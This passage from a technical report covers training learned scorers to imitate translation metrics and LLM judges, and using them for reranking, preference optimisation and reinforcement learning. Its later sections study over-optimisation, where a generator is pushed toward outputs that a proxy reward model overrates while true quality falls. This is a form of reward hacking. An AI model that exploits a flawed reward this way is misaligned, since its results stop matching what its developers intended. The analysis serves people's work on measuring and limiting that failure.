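| TQLite | Undisclosed, 12 billion | 56–57%, 55.0% | No single figure |

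The two COMET rows show Kendall correlations, which are 1 if the metric and the raters rank every pair of translations the same way and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The TQLite row uses the same measure of agreement as the judges' scores above.

Averages like these do not show where a student fails. The distilled COMET lost about 5% on well-resourced language pairs, but on pairs with little training data its correlation fell from 0.392 to 0.344. On English–Hausa it fell from 0.234 to 0.145, below plain ChrF at 0.186. xCOMET-lite lost 3% of its teacher's correlation on English–Russian and 18% on English–German. Without references, its average was 0.363, against the teacher's 0.385. Correlations on ordinary translations are also a poor guide to how well a student scores unusual ones, which strong optimisation tends to find.

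The strongest argument for imitation in these studies is the amount of training data it provides. The teacher used by Larionov and colleagues could label 14 million examples, while the human-rated collection they drew on has about 150,000. The same 278-million-parameter model reached a correlation of 0.388 through imitation but only 0.298 when trained on human ratings alone. If memory is the only constraint, however, a student may be unnecessary. Storing xCOMET-XXL's parameters at 3 bits each cut its memory use by 64% with no loss of correlation, though it ran at about a third of its normal speed on a consumer GPU.

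A student model can also be too small to benefit from imitating its teacher. In TQLite, imitation raised the 12-billion-parameter model's agreement with people on single sentences from 52.6% to 55.0%, but slightly lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's, from 53.4% to 53.1%. To train these students, Jawade and Wolfe started with 3 million translations and kept only the 99,214 on which the judges' scores were identical. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 examples, adding cases where the judges disagreed lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 51.2%. The filter removes noisy labels, but judges probably give identical scores most often when a translation has no errors, so the student may see few subtle mistakes. Jawade and Wolfe raise a similar concern about difficult cases.

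Agreement between judges doesn't rule out a shared bias. Jawade and Wolfe list inherited bias as a limitation but do not measure it. The student's overall agreement with human ratings can't reveal inherited bias either, because that measure mixes the teacher's mistakes with the student's own. A more direct test would use human-rated translations to check whether the student errs on the same ones as its teacher, and in the same direction.

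Although it learned from strong judges, the 12-billion-parameter student did no better on single sentences than CometKiwi, an older and much smaller metric (55.0% against 55.3%). The student was better at comparing whole systems, at 85.0% against 78.8%.

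## Using the scorer, and what each route costs

A developer with a trained scorer can use it to rerank the generator's outputs or to retrain the generator. Retraining takes more compute at the start, but afterwards the generator works without the scorer. The uses below are listed from least to most demanding.

| Use | Trained besides the scorer | Runs for each request | Can outputs improve beyond the original candidates? |
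|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | Nothing | Generator (many samples) and scorer | No |
| Distilling the scorer into a retriever | Retriever, and a generator that reads what it finds | Retriever and generator | Yes, the generator writes new text |
| Fine-tuning on top-rated candidates | Generator | Generator | Yes, mainly over repeated rounds |
| Preference optimisation | Generator | Generator | Yes |
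| Reinforcement learning | Generator | Generator | Yes |

### Reranking

Reranking works even with a generator whose parameters the developer can't change, such as a commercial model. Its cost falls on every request. Bhattacharyya and colleagues timed it on German–English, with 100 samples per sentence:

| System | BLEU | Time per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, five partial translations at a time | 33.87 | 572 ms |
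| Reranking, scorer reads the translation only | 35.68 | 749 ms |
| Reranking, scorer reads the source too | 37.58 | 836 ms |
| Reranking, separate German and English BERT models | 38.33 | 921 ms |

The best system takes only 61% longer than beam search, even though it produces twenty times as many translations, presumably because a GPU can generate many samples in parallel. A busy server has less spare capacity, so the extra computation would matter more there than it did in these timings.

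Reranking helped short sentences most. With the translation-only scorer, the gain was 2.6 BLEU for references of up to five words, 2.0 for six to ten words and 0.9 for longer ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think the scorer's training covers short sentences more fully. The candidates probably do too, since 100 samples include a larger share of the sensible translations of a four-word sentence than of a thirty-word one.

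### Passing the ranking to a retriever

In the task that He and colleagues studied, the candidates are sentences from a fixed collection, and this allows a large saving. Their scorer reads the given concepts and one sentence together, so 100 candidates take 100 passes through BERT. Their retriever encodes the concepts $c$ and the sentence $y$ separately, and rates the match by multiplying two vectors:

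$$s(c, y) = E_c(c)^\top E_s(y)$$

The developer can compute $E_s(y)$ for all 3.8 million sentences in advance. Each request then takes one pass for the concepts and a fast search through the stored vectors. Ordinary reranking can't do this because a translation system's candidates don't exist until the request arrives.

The drawback is that the retriever can't compare the concepts and the sentence word by word. As mentioned earlier, the scorer was a better teacher for the retriever than BLEU, and learning from it made up for much of this drawback:

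| Model that picks the sentences | Learned from | SPICE of the generator's output |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | No metric | 39.93 |
| Retriever | BLEU | 41.04 |
| Retriever | The scorer | 42.42 |
| Scorer | No metric | 42.26 |
| Scorer | BLEU | 43.37 |

The fast retriever scored slightly higher than a slow scorer that had never learned from a metric. Further rounds of distillation brought no significant improvement. He and colleagues call the remaining loss negligible, but that understates it. The retriever scored 0.95 points below its teacher, which is nearly as much as the 1.11 points the scorer had gained by learning from BLEU.

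### Fine-tuning on the best candidates

The simplest way to train the generator to produce outputs the scorer rates highly is to sample several outputs for each input, keep the highest-rated one, and run ordinary next-word training on the results. If the ratings for an input follow a normal distribution, the best of eight is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. A generator that learned to write outputs this good every time would match reranking with eight candidates while generating only one. If the developer then samples again from the improved generator, the new candidates have higher ratings on average, so repeated rounds can produce outputs rated higher than any in the first set.

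He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, describe a softer version that trains on all the candidates but gives each one a weight:

$$w(y) = \left(\frac{P_0(y \mid x)}{P_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}} \exp\left(\frac{A(y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

Here $A(y)$ is the output's rating minus the average rating for that input, rescaled to a standard spread. $P_0$ is the original generator and $P_t$ the current one, so the first factor reduces the weight of outputs that have become much more likely than they were at the start. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how close the new generator must stay to the original and current ones.

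In the first round, $P_t$ equals $P_0$, so only the exponential affects the weights. For the five candidates from the training section, rated 0.62, 0.55, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.10, setting $\alpha + \beta = 1$ gives the best candidate 44% of the weight and the worst 2%. With $\alpha + \beta = 0.25$, the best gets 82%. As the sum shrinks further, the method approaches fine-tuning on the top candidate alone, except that He, Zhao and colleagues cap the weights to keep training stable.

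### Preference optimisation

Training on top-rated outputs never uses the bad candidates as examples of what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. It takes pairs in which the metric or the scorer rates $y_w$ above $y_l$, and minimises

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

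where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls when the better output gains probability relative to the worse one, compared with the original generator. With a fixed set of pairs, the developer needs no sampling and no ratings during training. BLEU or a judge can label such a set directly, so a separate scorer is worthwhile only if there are too many pairs for the judge to label.

The DPO loss constrains only the relative probability of the two outputs in a pair. Training can therefore move probability to text that appears in neither output. This lets the generator go beyond its candidates, but nobody has rated the new text. Online DPO addresses this by sampling and labelling new pairs from the current generator during training.

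He, Zhao and colleagues compared several of these methods, using language models to supply the labels and ratings. GPT-4-Turbo then judged each trained model's outputs against reference responses. The table shows how often the model's output won and its average length in characters. RLOO and PPO are both reinforcement-learning algorithms. RLOO computes its baseline from the other samples for the same prompt, while PPO trains a separate network to predict the baseline.

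| Training | Summaries: wins | Length | Helpful dialogue: wins | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed pairs | 67.2% | 160 | 81.3% | 275 |
| DPO, new pairs during training | 78.5% | 207 | 89.8% | 654 |
| Fine-tuning on the top candidate | 98.1% | 409 | 88.3% | 502 |
| Weighted fine-tuning | 98.3% | 250 | 92.7% | 362 |
| Reinforcement learning, RLOO | 80.2% | 162 | 88.3% | 379 |
| Reinforcement learning, PPO | 65.9% | 146 | 72.9% | 185 |

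Differences in length make the win rates hard to compare. Fine-tuning on the top candidate produced summaries two and a half times as long as RLOO's, and judges often favour longer text. Weighted fine-tuning, the paper's own method, did as well with much shorter summaries. On helpful dialogue, plain fine-tuning on top candidates matched RLOO, although with longer answers. So it is doubtful that a developer needs reinforcement learning to get most of the benefit of a set of ratings.

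A second test in the same paper is useful to anyone labelling pairs. He, Zhao and colleagues had ten language models either choose between two responses or score each one separately, then checked which method agreed with people more often. Separate scoring did so for every model on every task where results were available. On summaries, for instance, Llama-3.1-405B agreed with people 79.3% of the time when it scored responses separately and 72.8% when it chose between them.

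### A critic that learns the metric

In reinforcement learning, a scorer can supply the reward or act as a *critic*, a network that learns to predict the reward and passes gradients back to the model during training. *RACT* (Lobel, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced a critic for recommender systems, where the metric is NDCG, a ranking measure from search engines. The recommender gives a probability to every film or song without sampling any words, so the critic's gradient can reach the recommender's parameters.

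Their example shows why they wanted one. Suppose a user likes the first two of four items. One recommender gives the items probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, which ranks the liked items first and gives an NDCG of 1. Another gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.05, which puts an unwanted item on top and lowers the NDCG to 0.693. The ordinary training loss is the negative log of the product of the two liked items' probabilities. It is 2.53 for the first recommender and 2.41 for the second, so training favours the second even though its ranking is worse.

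Their first critic took the complete prediction and the correct answers as input, more than 20,000 numbers in all, and failed to learn. The critic that worked has only three inputs: the ordinary loss $L$, the number $n_0$ of liked items the recommender has to find, and the number $n_1$ it is already given. The recommender first trains normally, then the critic learns to predict NDCG on that recommender's outputs, and finally the recommender trains to raise the critic's prediction. The critic has to keep learning during this last stage because the recommender's predictions change. Since $L$ depends on the correct answers, the critic can be used only in training, not to rerank recommendations for a new user.

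With so few inputs, the critic has less influence than the example suggests. The two counts are fixed for each user, so for the recommender's predictions $\pi$ the gradient is

$$\nabla_\pi\, \omega(L, n_0, n_1) = \frac{\partial \omega}{\partial L}\, \nabla_\pi L$$

This gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the ordinary loss, so the critic can only change how much each user counts. In the four-item example, a critic that predicts a lower NDCG for a higher loss would still score the second recommender higher.

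The gains were small but consistent. NDCG rose from 0.426 to 0.434 on MovieLens film ratings, from 0.385 to 0.392 on Netflix data and from 0.310 to 0.319 on a million-song dataset. LambdaRank, a hand-designed ranking loss, took about ten times as much computation per pass over the data, and with equal training time it scored 0.427, 0.386 and 0.308 on the same datasets. However, EASE, a simple linear model of which items go together, reached 0.393 on Netflix and 0.389 on the songs without a critic, though it took about 30 times as much computation to run on the songs.

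### The scorer as a reward

A text generator has to choose words, and the scorer's gradient can't pass through those choices. The scorer therefore usually supplies a single number to the policy-gradient methods described earlier. The generator can then produce outputs that were in no candidate list, and the scorer has to rate them even if they look nothing like its training data.

Developers accept that risk partly because some judges are elaborate. The recommender described in the *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) writes short explanations of why a user might like an item. Its judge for these explanations uses seven evaluators, one for each quality dimension, and another model that reviews their findings and returns one of three grades. The developers trained a reward model on these judgements and used it in reinforcement learning, so scoring each output takes one step instead of at least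 eight.

### Asking the judge during training

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of imitation against direct use in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and took every quality judgement from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google language model, either directly or through a scorer trained to imitate it.

In the imitation version, PaLM 2 XS compared pairs of summaries from an existing dataset of about 92,000 pairs. It compared each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position. A reward model built from PaLM 2 XS learned these preferences and then rated the policy's summaries during reinforcement learning.

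In the direct version there was no reward model. PaLM 2 XS graded each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average grade under the model's own probabilities, rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

$$s(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid x, y)$$

Human raters then compared the summaries. Longer ones tend to win, so the researchers also estimated win rates for summaries of equal length.

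| Comparison | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Direct version against the starting model | 74% | 65% |
| Imitation version against the starting model | 68% | 59% |
| Direct version against the imitation version | 60% | 56% |

The direct version was significantly better. Lee, Phatale and colleagues suggest two reasons. A reward model loses some information when it learns the judge's preferences, and it also goes *stale*, because it usually learns from the initial policy's outputs and training makes the policy's outputs less and less like those. A prompted judge avoids staleness because it isn't trained on the policy's outputs. Training a new reward model on the latest policy's outputs would also help, but it takes time.

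They did not test these reasons separately. The 92,000 pairs came from an older OpenAI project, so even at the start the reward model had not been trained on this policy's summaries, and "staleness" does not quite describe the problem in this experiment.

The two versions also asked PaLM 2 XS different questions. The direct version had it grade one summary at a time, while the other had it choose between two, which it did poorly. In 56% of pairs, it chose the same position even when the order of the summaries was swapped. Grading summaries separately avoids this problem, and He, Zhao and colleagues found in their tests that separate scores were more reliable in general. Part of the direct version's lead may therefore come from asking a better question.

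Information lost when the reward model learned to imitate PaLM 2 XS seems the least likely explanation. The reward model matched human preferences 66.4% of the time, compared with 62.7% for PaLM 2 XS itself. PaLM 2 XS was tested only on pairs where people had a clear preference, which should have been easier.

The experiment also doesn't test the main reason to imitate a judge, which is that a developer can make far fewer calls to a large one. Here the judge and the reward model were the same size, so imitation saved little or no compute per rating. When PaLM 2 L, the largest model in the family, labelled the pairs, the imitation version beat the starting model 71% of the time. That is close to the 74% for the small live judge, but nobody compared the two directly.

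### Reward models trained on the policy's own outputs

More recent work suggests that imitation can beat a live judge if the scorer learns from the right outputs. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta and two universities trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on hard mathematics problems. They wanted a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it decides whether an answer is correct. To train one, they sampled 16 answers per problem, had GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, label each as correct or incorrect, and trained Qwen3-32B to give the same verdicts on a balanced set of 18,774 examples. The scores are averages over five sets of competition problems:

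| Source of the reward | Score after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.20 |
| Best of three reward models that give a number without reasoning | 36.12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as live judge | 41.29 |
| Qwen3-32B as live judge, without extra training | 41.88 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B | 41.08 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on answers from Qwen3-8B | 40.41 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's own answers | 43.41 |

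Training the reward model on the policy's own answers helped, but training it on another model's answers was slightly worse than not training it at all. All three trained versions became more accurate at judging the kind of answers they were trained on, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would have missed the difference. The policy's own answers were sampled before reinforcement learning began, so by the staleness argument, the reward model trained on them should have got worse as reinforcement learning went on. Perhaps it did, but it still gave the best result.

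There are reasons to be cautious about the win over GPT-OSS-120B. Competition sets are small, so differences of one or two points could partly be chance. GPT-OSS-120B also probably had the reference answers when it labelled the training examples, since these problems come with them, but not when it acted as the live judge. If so, the trained model learned from better judgements than the live judge could make, much as a scorer learns from BLEU. The imitation also didn't save compute, because GPT-OSS-120B uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters at a time, while Qwen3-32B uses all 32 billion.

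Smaller scorers have had mixed results. In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that checks whether an answer matches the reference. On problems with simple answers, it was nearly as good a reward as GPT-OSS-120B. The policy's final score was 29.93 with the small checker and 30.45 with GPT-OSS-120B. On problems whose answers are matrices, equations and similar objects, the policy's score fell from 13.31 to 9.54 with the small checker but rose to 31.80 with GPT-OSS-120B.

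Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with a model of similar size. Their reward comes from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. They left Qwen3-1.7B unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations to predict GPT-4o's labels for whether a response met each criterion. On science questions, the classifier scored 0.835 out of 1 on macro-F1, which counts "met" and "not met" equally. Prompting the same model for a verdict scored only 0.443.

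Training with the classifier as the reward raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. A prompted judge with 8 billion parameters raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long to compute the rewards. The comparison didn't include GPT-4o as a live judge, so it doesn't show how much the policy lost by learning from an imitation. The task may also suit small scorers, since checking one criterion at a time is easier than deciding whether two long formulas are equal.

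### A cost example

These prices are invented, but they show what the choice depends on. A reinforcement-learning run takes 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight outputs per prompt, so it needs 76,800 ratings. Each call to the judge costs $0.002. Training a scorer takes 20,000 labelled outputs and $30 of computing, and using it for the whole run costs $2.

| | Live judge | Scorer, trained once | Scorer, three rounds |
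|---|---|---|---|
| Judge calls | $154 | $40 | $120 |
| Training the scorer | – | $30 | $90 |
| Running the scorer | – | $2 | $2 |
| Total | $154 | $72 | $212 |

The scorer costs less than half as much as the judge if one round of training is enough. If the developer has to relabel and retrain as the policy changes, three rounds already cost more than asking the judge every time. With $R$ rounds, the scorer is cheaper when the number of ratings $N$ satisfies

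$$0.002\,N > 70\,R + 0.000026\,N, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N > 35{,}500\,R \text{ (approximately)}$$

A run ten times as long would cost $1,536 with the judge and $230 with a scorer trained in three rounds. Imitation is therefore cheaper for long runs, even with frequent retraining, as long as the number of rounds grows more slowly than the length of the run.

When reranking 100 candidates per request, the judge costs $0.20 per request and the scorer about a quarter of a cent, so training the scorer breaks even after only about 355 requests. The generator doesn't change, so the scorer doesn't need retraining for policy drift.

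Cheaper labels would also change the result. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), a language model writes 80 small programs that do the judging. The programs labelled 20,000 pairs for roughly a fiftieth of what GPT-4 would have cost. Reward models trained on their labels scored about 4 points higher on a general benchmark than those trained on GPT-4's. With labels that cheap, three rounds in the example would cost about $94, nearly all of it for training the scorer.

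A live judge costs money and can also slow training, which may have to wait for its answers. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a judge that checks the work of computer-operating agents from a long series of screenshots. Excluding the time taken to run the agent and its environment, most of each training round was spent waiting for the judge. To reduce the wait, the developers start judging before the agent has finished.

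With BLEU as the metric, by contrast, all 76,800 ratings take only about a minute, so imitating BLEU saves money only by making reinforcement learning unnecessary. In exchange, the developer pays for sampling and reranking on every request.

### Which conditions favour which route

Reranking suits developers who can't change the generator or don't want to risk damaging it, and whose users can wait somewhat longer for an answer. It is also easy to undo. It becomes less attractive as a system handles more requests, because each request needs many samples. If the candidates come from a fixed collection, a distilled retriever avoids most of that computation.

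For a system with heavy traffic, it is usually better to retrain the generator, because the extra compute is needed only once. Fine-tuning on top-rated outputs is the natural method to try first, since it needs only ordinary training software and the developer can inspect the chosen outputs before training. Preference optimisation makes more sense for correcting a recurring fault in the generator, because its loss also uses the bad outputs.

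Reinforcement learning is worth the extra resources mainly when the generator rarely produces a good output but can improve gradually towards one. For a short run, or with a judge small enough to run locally, using the judge directly is simpler and avoids relying on a scorer that has gone out of date. Training a scorer to imitate the judge makes sense when the judge is expensive and the developer plans a long run or many runs, provided the scorer learns from outputs of the generator it will rate.

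## Why choosing the highest score magnifies errors

Reranking, fine-tuning on top-rated outputs and reinforcement learning all favour the outputs the scorer rates highest. An output can earn a high rating because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, so the selected outputs tend to be more overrated than the rest. *Over-optimisation* occurs when further selection or training keeps raising the score while quality stops rising or falls.

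### What a known error guarantees

Suppose that the scorer's rating $S$ is within $e$ of the metric's rating $M$ for every possible output. Let $\hat y$ be the scorer's choice and $y_b$ the candidate that the metric rates highest. The choice then loses

$$M(y_b) - M(\hat y) = \underbrace{M(y_b) - S(y_b)}_{\le\, e} + \underbrace{S(y_b) - S(\hat y)}_{\le\, 0} + \underbrace{S(\hat y) - M(\hat y)}_{\le\, e} \;\le\; 2e$$

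The middle term can't be positive because the scorer rated $\hat y$ highest. The number of candidates doesn't appear in the bound, so a scorer that is always within 0.03 of the metric loses at most 0.06 even among a million candidates. (For BLEU, $M$ here means the average over possible references.)

Developers can rarely check every possible output. A held-out test gives them an average, such as the root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ over the generator's outputs, and a small average can include a few large errors. The largest error among $n$ candidates is at most the square root of the sum of their squared errors, which averages no more than $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. The expected loss is therefore at most

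$$2\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

With 100 candidates and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, this bound is 0.6, which is nearly useless on a scale from 0 to 1. A more careful argument replaces the 2 with $\sqrt{2}$, but the resulting bound of 0.42 isn't much more useful.

At least some of the growth with $n$ is real rather than a weakness of the proof. A scorer that is wrong by 0.3 on one output in 100 and exact on all the others has a root-mean-square error of 0.03. A set of 100 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one misjudged output, and if the scorer rates that output too high, it may well choose it.

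Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure scorer error in the same way. They proved that *best-of-n selection*, the usual name for reranking $n$ candidates, can get worse once $n$ passes a critical threshold. They also proved that no selection method can guarantee a loss below a certain limit, which depends on how rare good outputs are. If the aim is to match a generator that always writes something from the best 1% of the current generator's outputs, the limit is $\tfrac14\sqrt{100}\,\varepsilon$, or 0.075 in this example.

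*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n with a softer rule that picks candidates at random, with higher-rated ones more likely. The paper's bound for the softer rule uses a weighted average of the scorer's errors. As the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n, the largest errors get more weight, until the bound depends only on the largest error.

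### A case where more candidates keep helping

These bounds cover the worst case. For a favourable case, suppose that the scorer's ratings, the metric's ratings and quality are all normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the scorer has a correlation of 0.8 with the metric, the metric has a correlation of 0.6 with quality, and the scorer's errors are independent of the metric's. The correlation between the scorer and quality is then $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$.

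Let $a_n$ be the average maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. Choosing by the scorer gains $0.48\,a_n$ standard deviations of quality, and choosing by the metric gains $0.6\,a_n$:

| Selection | Metric's rating of the choice | Quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 by the scorer | 1.23 | 0.74 |
| Best of 10 by the metric | 1.54 | 0.92 |
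| Best of 100 by the scorer | 2.01 | 1.20 |
| Best of 100 by the metric | 2.51 | 1.50 |

Choosing the best of 100 candidates with a cheap scorer gives better results than choosing the best of 10 with the metric itself. The scorer needs only 23 candidates to match the metric, so if the metric is too expensive to run on more than ten, an imperfect imitation may well give better results.

Adding candidates always helps here, but each one helps less than the last. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the classical result that $a_n$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2\log n}$ and approaches it for large $n$. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the quality of the scorer's choice only from 1.20 to 1.56.

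The assumption of independent errors matters because, with the same two correlations but related errors, the correlation between the scorer and quality could be anything from 0 to 0.96. At 0.96, the scorer's errors cancel much of the metric's error and choosing the best of 100 candidates gains 2.41, while at 0 they compound it and choosing the best gains nothing. A developer who checks the scorer against the metric and the metric against people can't tell these cases apart without also comparing the scorer with people.

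### A case where more candidates do harm

Now suppose that one output in 200 has a quality of −3 but gets the highest score of all. It might be a fluent sentence on the wrong subject, for instance. The other outputs behave as before. The chance that $n$ candidates include no bad output is $0.995^n$, so the expected quality of the choice is

$$0.995^n \times 0.48\,a_n \;-\; 3\,(1 - 0.995^n)$$

| Candidates | No bad outputs | One output in 200 is bad |
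|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1.20 | −0.45 |
| 1,000 | 1.56 | −2.97 |

Quality peaks at 12 candidates. By about 64, reranking is no better than taking a single random output, and with 1,000 the scorer almost always picks a bad one. This fault would hardly lower the scorer's accuracy on ordinary tests, because only 1% of random pairs contain a bad output.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a formula that covers both cases. Let an output's rank $u$ be the share of the generator's outputs that the scorer rates lower, and let $q(u)$ be the average quality of outputs at that rank. The highest rank among $n$ candidates has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the expected quality of the choice is

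$$V(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$. With 100 candidates, the chosen output is in the top 1% by score 63% of the time.

Gui and colleagues proved that $V(n)$ can fall only if $q(u)$ falls somewhere. If higher-rated outputs are always better on average, adding candidates never lowers $V(n)$, however noisy the scorer is. In the harmful case, $q(u)$ rises until $u = 0.995$ and then drops to −3. A fault confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of outputs can change $V(n)$ by at most $n\delta$ times the range of quality, so it can have almost no visible effect until $n$ gets close to $1/\delta$, which is 200 here.

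### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, instead. A 1.2-billion-parameter generator wrote pairs of answers to instructions, and the gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, the "proxies", learned from 90,000 of these choices. In this report's terms, the gold model is the metric and the proxies are scorers that imitate it.

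The researchers then optimised the generator against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and graded the results with the gold model. They measured how far the generator had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(P_{\text{new}}/P_{\text{old}})$ over the new outputs. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 3.6 for 100 candidates. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

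$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster initial gain, and a larger $\beta$ means the gain fades sooner. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

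The best-of-n curve declines gradually. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak were at 100 candidates, the gain would last until about five million. In the invented case above, the gain is gone by 64 candidates. The difference suggests that these proxies lost accuracy little by little, rather than through a single common fault at the top of their ratings.

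The curves average over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 candidates, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". Among 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which it rated much higher than "A sponge" and the gold model rated much lower. Among 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model also scored above "A sponge" (0.55 against 0.48), so the gold model evidently makes mistakes too. The experiment measures only scorer error, and the metric error between the gold model and people would add to it.

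Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. They look similar when plotted against the proxy's score instead. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy's score to reach the same gold score, but it peaked at a higher gold score.

The size of the scorer and the amount of training data both mattered:

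- **Scorer size.** Larger proxies reached higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all sizes, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxies grew.
- **Number of labels.** With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Above that, more data helped, and larger proxies generally improved faster.
- **Repetition.** Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, about the same as one pass (0.686). One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Random guessing would give 0.693.
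- **Generator size.** A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also proved an identity that helps to explain the decline. If the proxy's rating is the gold rating $M$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normal with mean 0, then

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(M)}{\operatorname{Var}(M) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

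At a correlation of 0.8, the fraction is 0.64, so each extra point from the proxy corresponds to 0.64 points from the gold model. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. It did fall in the experiment, so the errors can't have been of this simple kind. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that optimised outputs became unlike the proxy's training data, though they didn't test this separately.

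### How far more labels help

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model outputs as having independent, normally distributed gold ratings with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $N$ pairwise comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in gold score is at most

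$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pN)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Early on, $K$ limits the gain. Later the labels do, because they contain too little information to identify anything better.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, reranking up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log N}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for one in $\sqrt{N}$. A curve in $\log N$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that proxy, but the returns clearly diminish. Raising $N$ from 600 to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log N}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.

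Part of this improvement may come from a greater variety of prompts. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. A developer who collects more labels for the same prompts might gain less.

The theory also gives a rough rule for the number of candidates. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is close to $\log n - 1$, so $n$ can grow with the number of labels $N$, at a rate between $\sqrt{N}$ and $N$. Because $p$ is unknown, the rule gives only a growth rate.

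The formula gives an upper limit but doesn't explain why gold scores fall. In the proof, the scorer's rating is exactly the average gold rating given all the labels, and choosing the output with the highest such average can't reduce the expected gold score. Over-optimisation happens with a real scorer because training doesn't make its ratings match that average, and some outputs get ratings that the labels don't justify.

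### Heavy-tailed errors

The distribution of the scorer's errors also affects whether its highest ratings can be trusted. Suppose that a rating is an output's quality plus an independent error, and compare an output of quality 2 with one of quality 0. The table shows how many times likelier the better output is to receive a given rating, for three error distributions with scale 1:

| Rating | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
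|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 22,000 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 66 million | 7.4 | 2.4 |

Under normal errors, a very high rating is overwhelming evidence of quality, because an error that large almost never occurs. Under Laplace errors, the evidence stops getting stronger once the rating is high enough. Student-t errors are *heavy-tailed*: the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. A rating of 100 is then almost no evidence of quality, with a ratio of only 1.08, because the most likely explanation is a huge error.

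Gui and colleagues proved the general version for quality that lies within fixed limits. With normal errors, the chosen candidate's quality approaches the best possible as the number of candidates grows. With Laplace errors, it levels off above the generator's average. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to that average, no better than a random pick, but this can take many candidates. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality began to fall for Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom but was still rising with 30, although those errors are technically heavy-tailed too.

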